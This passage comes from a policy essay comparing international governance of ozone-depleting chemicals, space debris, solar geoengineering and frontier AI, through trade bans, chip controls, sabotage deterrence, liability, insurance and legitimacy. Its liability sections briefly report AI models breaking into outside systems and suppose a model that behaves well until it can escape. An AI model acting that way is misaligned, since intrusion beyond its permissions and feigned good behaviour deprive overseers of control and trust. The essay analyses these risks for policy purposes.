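If six others have joined, the next state still does better outside. Once seven have joined, the next state and every state after it do better inside, so seven is the tipping point. A payment of 1 to each new member would lower that threshold to six. But if trade with each partner were worth only 0.2, a state facing nine members would lose 1.8 by staying out and 2 by joining, so it would stay out however many others had joined.

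The example has two stable outcomes, one in which every state joins and one in which none does. Governments therefore need some assurance that others will join, and the Montreal Protocol provided it by taking effect only when enough large consumers of ozone-depleting substances had ratified it.

States must also believe that members will impose the ban, even though refusing to trade usually hurts both sides. Barrett argues that the threat was credible because of leakage. If production had moved to non-parties, members would have paid for cuts that achieved little, so they had their own reason to close their markets. He says the threat was enough, so the parties never had to apply the restrictions.

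Some statistical evidence supports this. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used the dates on which governments ratified the Protocol to estimate how much they influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite it as showing that early members caused others to join because of the trade restrictions. The estimate depends on Wagner's model of how governments decide, but it is better evidence than the fact that every state eventually joined.

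Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that the method would work as well with general tariffs, because the targets can retaliate. In their laboratory experiment, groups that needed a majority to tie trade to the public good tried it less often than groups in which any one player could do so, but they coordinated better and ended up better off overall.

### Did the United States need persuading?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the trade ban a much smaller part in the Montreal Protocol's success. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he argues that the Protocol succeeded largely because the United States wanted it, and that the United States wanted it because the expected benefits far exceeded the costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country benefits of $3,575 billion, in 1985 dollars, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States made the same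 cuts alone, the cost would be the same and the benefits would still be $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost.

The agency projected that American cuts alone would mostly delay the loss of ozone. The ozone layer would be 50% thinner by 2100 without controls and 49% thinner with only American cuts. The delay was still valuable, because without controls more than five million Americans were projected to die of skin cancer by 2165. These figures rest on a long forecast and a low discount rate, which gives harm to future generations nearly the same weight as harm today. Even if the figures were ten times too high, the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the costs.

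Substitutes kept down the cost of limiting CFCs. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, came out in favour of international limits, apparently because work on replacements was going well. DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, and a treaty would open foreign markets to them. European officials suspected that American firms had already developed substitutes in secret.

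The two explanations are mostly compatible because they concern different countries. Sunstein's figures explain why a rich and powerful state pushed for deep cuts, but not why India joined. The tipping argument alone can't explain the first push, because some state had to act before others could follow. Sunstein accepts that developing countries needed payment and that the trade sanctions gave a strong incentive to comply, while Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable". Pressure on outsiders probably extended a coalition whose leading members already wanted to act, but it is much less likely that pressure could have created one.

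No government has a comparable calculation for AI. If the United States alone limited its most capable models, it would remove the danger those models pose, but Chinese developers could continue, and many American officials would consider losing the lead dangerous in itself.

### Satellites and the price of a market

A single jurisdiction can sometimes apply its rules to foreign companies without a treaty. A company that wants to sell satellite services in the United States needs permission from the FCC, even if another country licensed its satellites, so the five-year disposal limit applies to foreign operators too. OneWeb, a British-licensed company, received this permission in 2017 on condition that it get its plan to limit debris approved.

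Requiring satellite operators to meet debris rules before they can serve the American market works unusually well for low orbits. Satellites there circle the whole planet, so an operator can't use a separate, compliant fleet just for American customers. Foreign companies can also satisfy the FCC by showing that their own government supervises them effectively, which gives other governments a reason to write similar rules.

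The EU's proposed Space Act would use the same method. Foreign operators would have to meet its standards and register before serving European customers, unless the Commission recognised their home country's rules as equivalent. Fines could reach 2% of a company's worldwide turnover. That November, the American government objected that the draft would place unacceptable burdens on its companies, although the FCC has long set conditions for European companies.

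Regulators can't use market access to put pressure on an operator that doesn't want to enter their market. In August 2024 the upper stage of a Chinese rocket broke up at about 800 kilometres after delivering satellites for a Chinese internet constellation, and left more than 300 trackable pieces. Neither the US nor the EU had a licence it could have refused to prevent this. A single regulator can also end the rules it has set. In October 2025 the FCC proposed replacing its entire satellite rulebook with one designed for faster licensing.

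The European Union's AI Act also relies on access to the European market. This puts pressure on a company that wants European customers, but hardly any on one that keeps its most capable model for its own use.

### Stopping a free driver

A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would do little against a state determined to cool the planet. Such a state would not need to trade in anything that members control, since oil refineries produce sulphur in enormous quantities. Restricting jet engines would be more effective because so few countries make them, but the United States and China are the states best able to resist outside pressure. Paying a state not to deploy stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would encourage others to threaten deployment in the hope of being paid too.

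The remaining option is countermeasures, which Parker, Horton and Keith examined in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018). A state could release a warming agent, such as a strong greenhouse gas, to offset the cooling, or it could try to remove the particles or make them fall out of the air sooner. Nobody has developed either method. The idea is that a free driver has no reason to pay for cooling that it expects others to cancel.

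Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz modelled this contest in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (2019). In their model, the free driver no longer gets its way. States may instead agree to leave the climate alone, agree on a joint programme, or deploy opposing interventions, which leaves them worse off. The outcome depends mainly on how far apart their preferred temperatures are.

Such a fight would be dangerous even if the temperature never changed. Suppose one state adds 1°C of cooling and another cancels it with 1°C of warming from greenhouse gases. The average temperature stays the same, but average rainfall falls, because reflecting sunlight reduces rain by more than the gases increase it. If each side then doubles its effort, the failure of either programme would expose everyone to a 2°C change. Even stopping together would be unsafe, because the reflective particles would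 be gone within a year or two, while most of the suitable gases would stay in the air for longer.

The threat of counter-geoengineering may also be hard to believe. A hot country that opposed SAI because of its effect on the monsoon would have to make itself hotter to carry out the threat. The threat is most credible from a cold state that would welcome some warming, but such a state has no special claim to decide for the others.

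### The chip bottleneck

AI has a supply bottleneck that is more useful for putting pressure on states than any that existed for solar geoengineering or ozone-depleting chemicals. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones used to train AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so they bind TSMC as well as American firms.

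China still gets access to restricted AI chips despite the controls. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad. The United States' own interest in selling chips further weakens the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

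Restricting chip supplies also weakens the leverage they provide, because each restriction gives China another reason to pay for its own chip industry. Chinese companies such as Huawei already make AI chips, though fewer and less efficient ones. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban didn't have this weakness, because a non-party that built its own CFC plant would still have lost its export markets.

A state outside the Montreal Protocol could restore its trade by obeying the limits. The biggest difference with American chip controls is that they offer China no such option, because their purpose is to hold back a rival. They may slow Chinese AI, but they give China no incentive to accept safety rules, since nobody has made those rules a condition of supply.

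Chip exporters could instead promise chips to any state that accepted inspections and limits on training. In Barrett's terms, access to chips would be the trade that members share. India or the Gulf states might well join, because they want large data centres and can't make the chips. China matters most, but such an offer would influence it least, so it would have to be a founding member.

A government can also cut off access to a finished model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The order worked much faster than any treaty procedure, but it worked because the company was American and kept the models on servers it controlled. The same order could not have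 recalled published weights or forced a Chinese developer to withdraw a model. It also gave foreign governments a reason to doubt any American promise of lasting access.

### What members could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses sharing computing power, access to AI systems and money earned from AI. Any of these could reward states for accepting limits.

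The Multilateral Fund is a poor guide to what it would cost to compensate states for giving up frontier AI. The Fund pays for identifiable expenses, such as converting a factory, which an engineer can estimate. A state that gave up building frontier AI would lose an unknown amount of growth and military power, so no one could calculate what it was owed. The Fund has also granted only $4.5 billion in 35 years, whereas the four biggest American technology companies together spent more than that on capital investment in an average week of 2025, much of it on AI.

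Most countries, however, would lose less, because they were never going to build a frontier model. They want to use one and be sure that nobody will cut them off. Offering them access through a developer's servers would work better than giving them the weights, because the developer can withdraw access from a state that breaks the agreement. But members would have to guarantee that they would not withdraw it for any other reason, and the events of June 2026 make that guarantee harder to believe.

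### Threatened sabotage

If the leading states can't be bought or cut off, they might still deter each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage it, starting with covert interference in the training run. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Because each side expects this, neither would make the attempt. The paper argues that the great powers are already close to this position, and recommends that they make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

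A rough calculation suggests how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let *G* be what a state gains if its project succeeds, *C* what it loses if rivals wreck it, and *s* the chance that they do. The state holds back only if *sC* > (1 − *s*)*G*, or:

*s* > *G*/(*G* + *C*)

A 50% chance of sabotage is enough to deter if the gain and the loss are equal, but the chance has to exceed 91% if the gain is ten times the loss. People who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance think the gain is very large compared with the cost of a data centre. By their reasoning, deterrence needs either nearly certain sabotage or a threat of much heavier punishment.

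Critics of the plan mainly object that rivals cannot reliably observe each other's progress in AI. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a rival could miss a decisive advance, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack without cause. Satellites cannot photograph an improvement in training methods. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state following this plan would have to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, against a project that may be harmless.

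Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact red lines. That is true of nuclear deterrence, and states probably would consider sabotage if they feared losing control of their future. But bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would still be an act of war, and it might only delay a developer that kept copies of the weights elsewhere. Like the threat of counter-geoengineering, the threat of sabotage is useful mainly as a reason to negotiate, and both sides would need some form of inspection to avoid carrying it out by mistake.

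### Looking for a substitute

All of these instruments would be easier to use if complying with the rules cost less, as it did once chemical firms could replace CFCs. A substitute for dangerous AI would have to give customers most of what they want without the dangerous ability, and the companies that now sell the dangerous version would have to be able to profit from the substitute.

The nearest candidate so far is a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, which matters because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are published. But they could still use dangerous information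 supplied in a question. They were also small, and a much more capable model might work out what its developers had left out.

Filtering of this kind could provide a substitute for one hazardous product, openly published models that know a lot about pathogens, and most users would lose little. It is less promising for computer security, where the same skill is both useful and dangerous, and it does nothing about a model that pursues aims of its own. Nobody yet has a substitute that addresses that danger, which would be a way to make very capable models reliably controllable without making them much less useful.

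Governments can agree on a binding rule before filtering methods are finished. The prospect of a rule could speed up their development, as it did for CFC substitutes. A ban on publishing the weights of models with serious biological-weapons knowledge, starting on a set date, would give AI companies a reason to get better at filtering that knowledge out. Chinese developers would find this easier to accept than a ban on publishing any weights, because they could keep giving away models that lack that knowledge.

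## Liability for harm

A ban with a start date gives companies a reason to prevent one harm that lawmakers have foreseen. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, can also cover harms that lawmakers did not foresee, and it lets each company look for the cheapest way to prevent them.

Under fault liability, a victim has to prove that the defendant caused the harm and acted carelessly or on purpose. Strict liability requires proof only that the defendant caused the harm, so even a careful defendant pays. Horton, Parker and Keith (2015) explain in *Liability for Solar Geoengineering* that treaties on dangerous activities mostly use strict liability, partly because victims would struggle to prove what a careful operator should have done in a complex technical field. Most of these treaties make private operators pay, and many require them to carry insurance.

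State responsibility arises when a state breaks an international obligation, for example by failing to supervise a dangerous activity. A state can also be liable for damage from a lawful activity, but governments have rarely agreed to this. A compensation fund pays victims out of a common pool, usually because the liable party can't pay or has reached a legal cap. The best-known fund covers oil spills from tankers, and oil importers must contribute to it.

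The prospect of paying deters a company only if victims can identify what harmed them, the company has enough money, a court or claims body can make it pay, and somebody is left to claim. Suppose an activity has a probability *p* of causing a harm of *H*, the victims have a chance *s* of winning, and the company is worth *A*. Its expected liability is:

*p* × *s* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*)

The expected harm is *pH*, where *p* is the probability of the harm and *H* is its cost. A company that cares only about money will spend less on safety than the expected harm justifies if victims would probably lose in court, or if the harm would cost far more than the company is worth.

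### The satellite that fell on Canada

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is strictly liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage in orbit, the state is liable only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. This distinction makes sense because people on the ground have no part in the activity, while satellite operators all expose one another to risk. The treaty text in McGill University's *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* limits "damage" to death, injury, impaired health, and loss of or damage to property. A state that fills an orbit with debris therefore owes no compensation under the convention unless the debris causes damage of this kind.

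Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over north-western Canada in January 1978. Search teams found debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. Canada's statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), gives the total cost of the search and clean-up as just under C$14 million.

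Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, a legal analysis of the case, explains that the claim covered only extra costs, not interest or the staff and equipment that Canada would have paid for anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost, without expressly admitting liability.

This was about as easy as cases in international law get, because the Soviet Union had admitted the satellite was its own and could afford to pay, and Canada did not have to prove fault. The Soviet Union could still argue about what counted as damage, since most of the debris had fallen on empty land. *Confronting Space Debris Through the Regime Evolution Approach* (Hasin, 2021) points out that an award from a claims commission under the treaty would have been binding only if both governments had agreed to that. A state that expects to pay half of a modest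 bill after three years of diplomacy has only a weak incentive to build safer satellites.

### The collision that led to no claim

The first real test of the fault rule came in 2009, when Iridium 33, a working American satellite, collided over Siberia with Cosmos 2251, a Russian satellite that had been dead since about 1995. The law did not clearly support blaming the owner of the dead satellite, although most people probably would.

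The treaty does not define fault, but fault implies that somebody could have acted differently. Von der Dunk (2010), in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind*, notes that Russia had no way to move Cosmos 2251 by then, and that no binding rule had required it to dispose of the satellite while it still could. A literal reading might put the fault on Iridium, which could move its satellite but had no particular reason to. The public forecast that day had a margin of error of several kilometres. CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009) records that the forecast predicted the two satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, and that this was not the closest pass it predicted for an Iridium satellite that week.

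It was also unclear who could sue whom. Iridium had bought a launch on a Russian rocket from the Baikonur spaceport in Kazakhstan, so Russia was legally a launching state of the American satellite as well as its own. The treaty deals with claims by outsiders and contains little on a launching state that damages an object it also launched. The United States could have denied being a launching state of Iridium 33 because a private company had arranged the launch.

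The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* concludes that neither side had enough evidence to prove fault for the collision. Neither had much reason to try. Iridium had a spare satellite, and Russia had lost a defunct one. Both governments also knew that fragments might hit a third country's satellite for decades, and a finding of fault in the first collision would have decided who paid for any later ones.

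A victim of those fragments would find it harder to prove who was responsible. Tracking networks miss at least 29 in 30 of the pieces larger than a centimetre. When one of these hits a satellite, the operator sees only that the satellite has gone silent or started to tumble. Nobody can go up to examine the damage, and even a recovered chip of metal might not be traceable to a particular rocket, so *s* in the formula above is close to zero. Hasin considers the threat of liability for debris ineffective.

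Von der Dunk proposes agreeing on binding disposal rules first. A court could then find a state at fault for leaving a satellite in orbit past the deadline, without having to decide what a prudent operator would have done. This would help with collisions between large objects, but not with untracked fragments.

### A price charged before the harm

Economists have suggested charging operators for the risk they create, which avoids the need to trace damage to a particular operator. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, modelled a yearly fee on every commercial satellite in low orbit, equal to the expected cost it imposes on other operators. The best fee in their model rises from about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 to about $235,000 in 2040. These amounts are 0.7% and 11% of the average yearly profit from a satellite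 in 2015.

The fee raises the long-run value of the satellite industry from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion. Most of the immediate gain comes from operators launching fewer satellites while orbits are overcrowded. Removing debris adds much less value in the model. Even if somebody removed half of all debris every year at no cost, the industry would recover at most 9.5% of the value that overcrowding destroys, because safer orbits would attract more launches until the risk had risen again.

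If the fee also applied to dead satellites, an operator that left one in orbit for twenty extra years would owe $4.7 million at the 2040 rate, about thirty times the fine Dish paid for its failed disposal. Each government could collect the fee from its own companies and keep the money, as long as they all charged the same rate. A government that charged less would attract operators and leave other countries with the risk.

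Rao and colleagues describe their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Their data end in 2017, before SpaceX began launching its large constellation, and they think the dollar amounts are probably too high for small satellites. Their main point does not depend on the exact numbers. Debris comes from many sources and harms many victims, so regulators can estimate the average risk from a satellite much more easily than a court can trace a particular fragment to its source.

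### Who caused the drought?

A country that suffered a drought during an SAI programme would know who was running the programme but could not prove that SAI had caused the drought. SRM360's *Will Scientists Know if SRM Caused Extreme Weather?* explains that scientists could still estimate how much SAI had changed the odds by running climate models many times with and without the programme and comparing how often such a drought occurs. If the annual chance were 5% without SAI and 8% with it, SAI would account for 1 − 5/8, or 37.5%, of such droughts during the programme, but nobody could tell which ones.

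Courts usually require a victim to show that the harm would probably not have happened but for the defendant's act. With SAI's share at 37.5%, every victim loses, because each drought would more likely than not have happened anyway. If SAI had raised the chance of drought to 11% instead, its share would be 55%, and every victim would recover their full losses. A court that accepted probabilistic attribution could award 37.5% of each loss, or $3.75 billion for a drought that cost $10 billion. Over many years, these payments would add up to the extra harm that SAI had caused.

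That solution depends on the accuracy of climate models. SRM360 expects confident answers about heatwaves but much less certain ones about droughts and storms, which worry governments most. Even the overall pattern of an SAI programme takes years to recognise. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) trained a statistical classifier on simulations of five strategies with the same global temperature target. It could not reliably identify the strategy from the climate until 8 to 14 years after the programme began. Earlier work found that uncoordinated injections at a single latitude could be told apart within about two years, so a lone state's programme may be easier to recognise. Both results come from simulations, and attributing one dry summer to a programme is still much harder than recognising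 the programme.

Governments would also have to agree on a baseline for measuring harm. A region might have had a 3% chance of severe drought before industrialisation, 7% in a warmer world and 5% with SAI. The operator could say that it had made drought less likely, while farmers could say that the climate was still worse than it used to be. Both would be right, but the farmers' complaint is against the countries that emitted the greenhouse gases. If SAI increased the risk in one region, the operator could not escape liability by showing that it had helped everyone else. Horton and colleagues found no legal precedent for such a defence.

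If solar geoengineering cut national income by about 1% in the worst-affected countries, as Horton and colleagues assumed, the yearly damage would be about $10 billion for an economy the size of Indonesia's and $100 billion for one the size of China's. Myles Allen, an Oxford climate scientist who works on attribution, worries that whoever deployed solar geoengineering would seem to have taken on liability for the world's weather.

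### Paying when the rain fails

In 2015 Horton and his co-authors thought liability was unlikely to be an insurmountable obstacle to SAI, and pointed to the oil-spill funds as one model. A similar fund for SAI could collect money from the deploying states in advance, so victims would not depend on those states' later willingness to pay. But if the fund paid only for harm caused by SAI, its officials would have to settle the same scientific disputes as a court would.

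Horton has since become more doubtful about ordinary liability. In his *Solar Geoengineering Landscape Analysis*, written for the Rockefeller Foundation, he calls it unsuitable for droughts and floods. He suggests parametric insurance instead, which pays a fixed sum when a measurement such as rainfall crosses an agreed threshold, so nobody has to show what caused the drought or flood. Horton and Keith (2019), in *Multilateral parametric climate risk insurance*, propose that states that favour SAI offer this insurance at a discount to any state that agrees not to obstruct the programme.

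Without SAI, a country with a 5% yearly chance of severe drought would pay a fair premium of $500 million a year for a policy that pays $10 billion when one occurs. If the sponsors believe that SAI will cut the chance to 3%, they can offer the policy for $300 million a year. If they are right, the premiums will cover the payments on average. If the chance rises to 8% instead, payments will average $800 million a year, and the sponsors will have to cover the other $500 million. The risk of this loss gives them a reason to do careful research before they begin. An opponent who doubts their models can ask them to back those models with money.

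The insurance scheme has a weakness that insurers call basis risk, which is the chance that the measurement misses the real damage. If a year's rain falls in one week and the crops die, a policy based on the yearly total pays nothing. Insurance can't satisfy people who object to anyone controlling the planet's temperature, and it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to measure. The sponsors would have to keep paying for decades, and the scheme would need a way to enforce that.

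Governments already run such schemes on a small scale. By 2019, 59 states belonged to three regional pools, and the Caribbean pool paid out $61.4 million in 2017, less than a hundredth of the $10 billion in the example. Horton, Lefale and Keith revised the idea in *Parametric Insurance for Solar Geoengineering* after studying the Pacific pool. They now see it mainly as a bargain among rich countries, and acknowledge that it assumes broad support in those countries for insuring poorer ones.

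The ozone regime never solved these problems. Nobody could trace a skin cancer in Australia to CFCs from a particular factory, and the Montreal Protocol has no scheme to compensate victims. Its Multilateral Fund pays countries that would otherwise have caused more harm. Governments can therefore do without liability if they can agree on what to limit and can check that the limits are being met.

### Suing an AI developer

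Harm from AI is sometimes much easier to trace than harm from orbital debris or drought. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what users asked and what the model did. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such records of how others use them, and a criminal might have altered the model before using it. Even with a clear record, the developer could argue that the criminal, who chose to do harm, should bear the blame.

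The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such cases easier for victims. It would have kept the requirement of fault but let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

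Europeans will still have the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, property damage or the loss of personal data. The victim has to show that the product was defective, although courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

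The United States has no federal statute on who pays for harm from AI, so victims rely mostly on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Its law on frontier developers, SB 53, provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state can seek. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, including her claim that its app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on that claim.

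These rules suit harms to a few people by a company that can pay. They are much weaker against a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Assume that victims always win in court and that the developer is worth $100 billion:

| Harm, with a 1% chance | Expected harm | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
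| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

If a company is worth $100 billion, any harm it causes beyond that amount costs it nothing more. Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would halve a 1% risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. It would reduce expected harm by $50 billion but the company's expected liability by only $500 million, so a company guided by liability alone would not buy it. A developer worth $3 trillion would have a somewhat stronger incentive, but its expected liability without the safeguard would be $30 billion, less than a third of the $100 billion in expected harm. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to sue, so the expected liability would be zero.

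### Punishing near misses

The American law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should hold developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous AI systems, since victims can't be expected to prove which precaution a developer should have taken when nobody knows how to make the systems safe. Under his proposal, if a smaller accident revealed a risk of harm too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while the company still existed and had money.

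If the developer worth $100 billion also had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that a court could deal with, the court would have to award $990 billion after that accident to make up the missing $99 billion of expected liability. The company could not pay that much. But if it stood to lose everything it had in either event, its expected liability would rise from $1 billion to $11 billion. A safeguard that halved both risks would then reduce its expected liability by $5.5 billion, so it would be worth paying $2 billion for. If the chance of catastrophe were only 0.01%, punitive damages of about $9.9 billion after the smaller accident would cover the whole shortfall.

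Liability for near misses can therefore provide much of the deterrent, and for some risks all of it, if the near misses happen before the catastrophe and have the same causes. The causes may differ, since a filter that prevented embarrassing accidents might do nothing to stop a model that behaved well until it had a chance to escape. Weil would impose the heaviest damages where the precautions against a small accident would also do most to prevent a large one. That is the right principle, but judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened.

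American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the actual harm would be constitutional. An award of $9.9 billion for an accident that did $50 million of damage would be 198 times the harm. Legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but perhaps not the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

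Heavy damages would also give developers a reason to hide accidents. Anthropic itself disclosed the four cases in which its models broke into outside systems, and it might have hesitated if each disclosure had exposed it to a claim for billions. Weil's scheme would therefore need a duty to report incidents and a penalty for concealing them.

### Insurance and its limits

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. An insurer with its own money at stake might inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more if they were poor. Cristian Trout makes a similar proposal in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), based on nuclear power. American reactor operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that cover can pay for, every operator in the country must contribute,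 up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how the others run their reactors.

A mutual scheme of this kind could suit frontier AI, where a few companies already watch one another closely. But the nuclear law also caps what operators owe, and $16 billion is a small fraction of $10 trillion. Even the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, have a combined capital of only a little over $700 billion. Insurers have also been wary of much smaller AI risks. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use standard policy forms to exclude generative AI from general business cover.

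In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout suggests that the government insure the largest risks and charge each developer a fee based on the risk it creates. Like an orbital-use fee, this would not depend on tracing the harm afterwards or on anyone surviving to claim compensation. For a 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm, the fee would be about $100 billion. A developer worth $100 billion would have to reduce the risk or stop, because the fee would consume roughly its entire value.

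The fee would be hard to set. Regulators can estimate collision risk from decades of data on objects in orbit, but for AI catastrophes Trout would have to rely on surveys of experts, including the developers. Experts' estimates range from well under 1% to more than 50%, so the fee for the same model could be trivial or ruinous depending on whom the government believed. A minimum fee based on the more cautious estimates of risk would be easier to defend than an exact price, and developers could earn reductions by passing tests set in advance. As with the orbital-use fee, other countries would need to charge something similar, or developers could move to one that charged nothing.

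## Legitimate decisions without unanimous consent

A fee makes a developer pay for a risk, but it doesn't give the developer the right to expose other people to it. Legitimacy, the right to decide for others, has two senses. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it is entitled to decide, and sociological legitimacy if people accept that it is. If a government won wide support for a cooling programme that ruined a minority's harvests, it would have sociological legitimacy but hardly normative legitimacy.

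Legitimacy also differs from trust. Peterson reports that participants in the Washington dialogue of June 2026 saw trust as personal, whereas legitimacy lets institutions function even without trust. India and Pakistan could accept the result of a vote on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) without trusting each other, as long as both accepted the rules for holding it.

### Where legitimacy comes from

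Consent is the simplest source of legitimacy. A state that ratifies a treaty has agreed to its limits and has little reason to object when others enforce them. Under representative government, a parliament can bind voters who opposed a law, because they had a part in choosing its members and can replace them. A fair procedure gives the losers a reason to accept a decision if they had a hearing, the same rules applied to everyone and they could appeal. Good results also add legitimacy. Few people ask how the parties to the Montreal Protocol choose its committees, because the ozone layer is recovering.

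Planetary risks weaken all of these except fair procedure. Under international law, states give consent, so a general who seized power can consent for people who never chose him. Voters in one country can't authorise their government to endanger another. Governments would have to decide on SAI before anyone knew how it would turn out, so good results would come too late to legitimise the decision.

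### A say for everyone affected

Many political theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Under this all-affected principle, it is wrong for a company in California or a ministry in Beijing to decide how much danger people in Lagos must live with without giving them a say. UN Secretary-General António Guterres applied the principle to AI in November 2026, arguing that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

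The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply. Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until after the vote. Including everyone whom any option might affect solves this problem, but it gives almost everybody a say in almost everything. That would be absurd for a town's parking rules, but not for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which would affect everyone.

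Unequal stakes are a harder problem. One vote per state gives Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people the same weight as India's 1.4 billion. If votes were allotted by population, India could outvote all the small island states together on whether those islands survive. Weighting votes by what each country stands to lose sounds fairer, but governments would exaggerate their losses. People not yet born, who may have the most at stake, can't vote under any rule.

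A formal say may also give people little power. The University of Amsterdam summarises work by legal and scientific critics who object to the idea that taking part in research governance can replace the power to decide. A village that a funder consults about a balloon flight still can't stop another government from deploying SAI ten years later.

Some people are excluded before they can be heard. In DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, Whitney Peterson and Shuchi Talati describe two meetings in Reykjavik in October 2026 where SRM was a prominent subject. People from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities were a small share of those at the second meeting, partly because Iceland is expensive and hard to reach, so the host's choice of city excluded many of them regardless of who was invited.

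### Does a planetary risk need everyone's consent?

Some people go further than asking for a say and argue that nobody may impose a planetary risk unless everyone agrees. The argument has five steps:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of grave harm wrongs them unless they have agreed to it.
2. Deploying SAI, or building an AI system that could escape human control, exposes everyone on Earth to such a risk.
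3. Nobody can avoid the risk by staying out of the activity, so living with it does not count as agreeing to it.
4. Some people have not agreed, and nobody could obtain the agreement of eight billion people.
5. Nobody may therefore take the step.

The first premise needs the word "serious" because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and a rule that banned driving would be no use to anyone. The third premise rules out the usual justification for cars, that most people accept the danger in return for using the roads. The fourth is plainly true, since even if only one person in a million refused, 8,000 people would refuse.

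The hardest objection to requiring unanimous consent is that holding back also exposes people to risks they never agreed to. Farm workers in Pakistan did not consent to the warming that stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) might reduce. If a halt in AI development delayed a cure for a fatal disease, patients would suffer from the delay without having agreed to it. Requiring everyone's agreement for every option would therefore forbid all of them, including carrying on as before.

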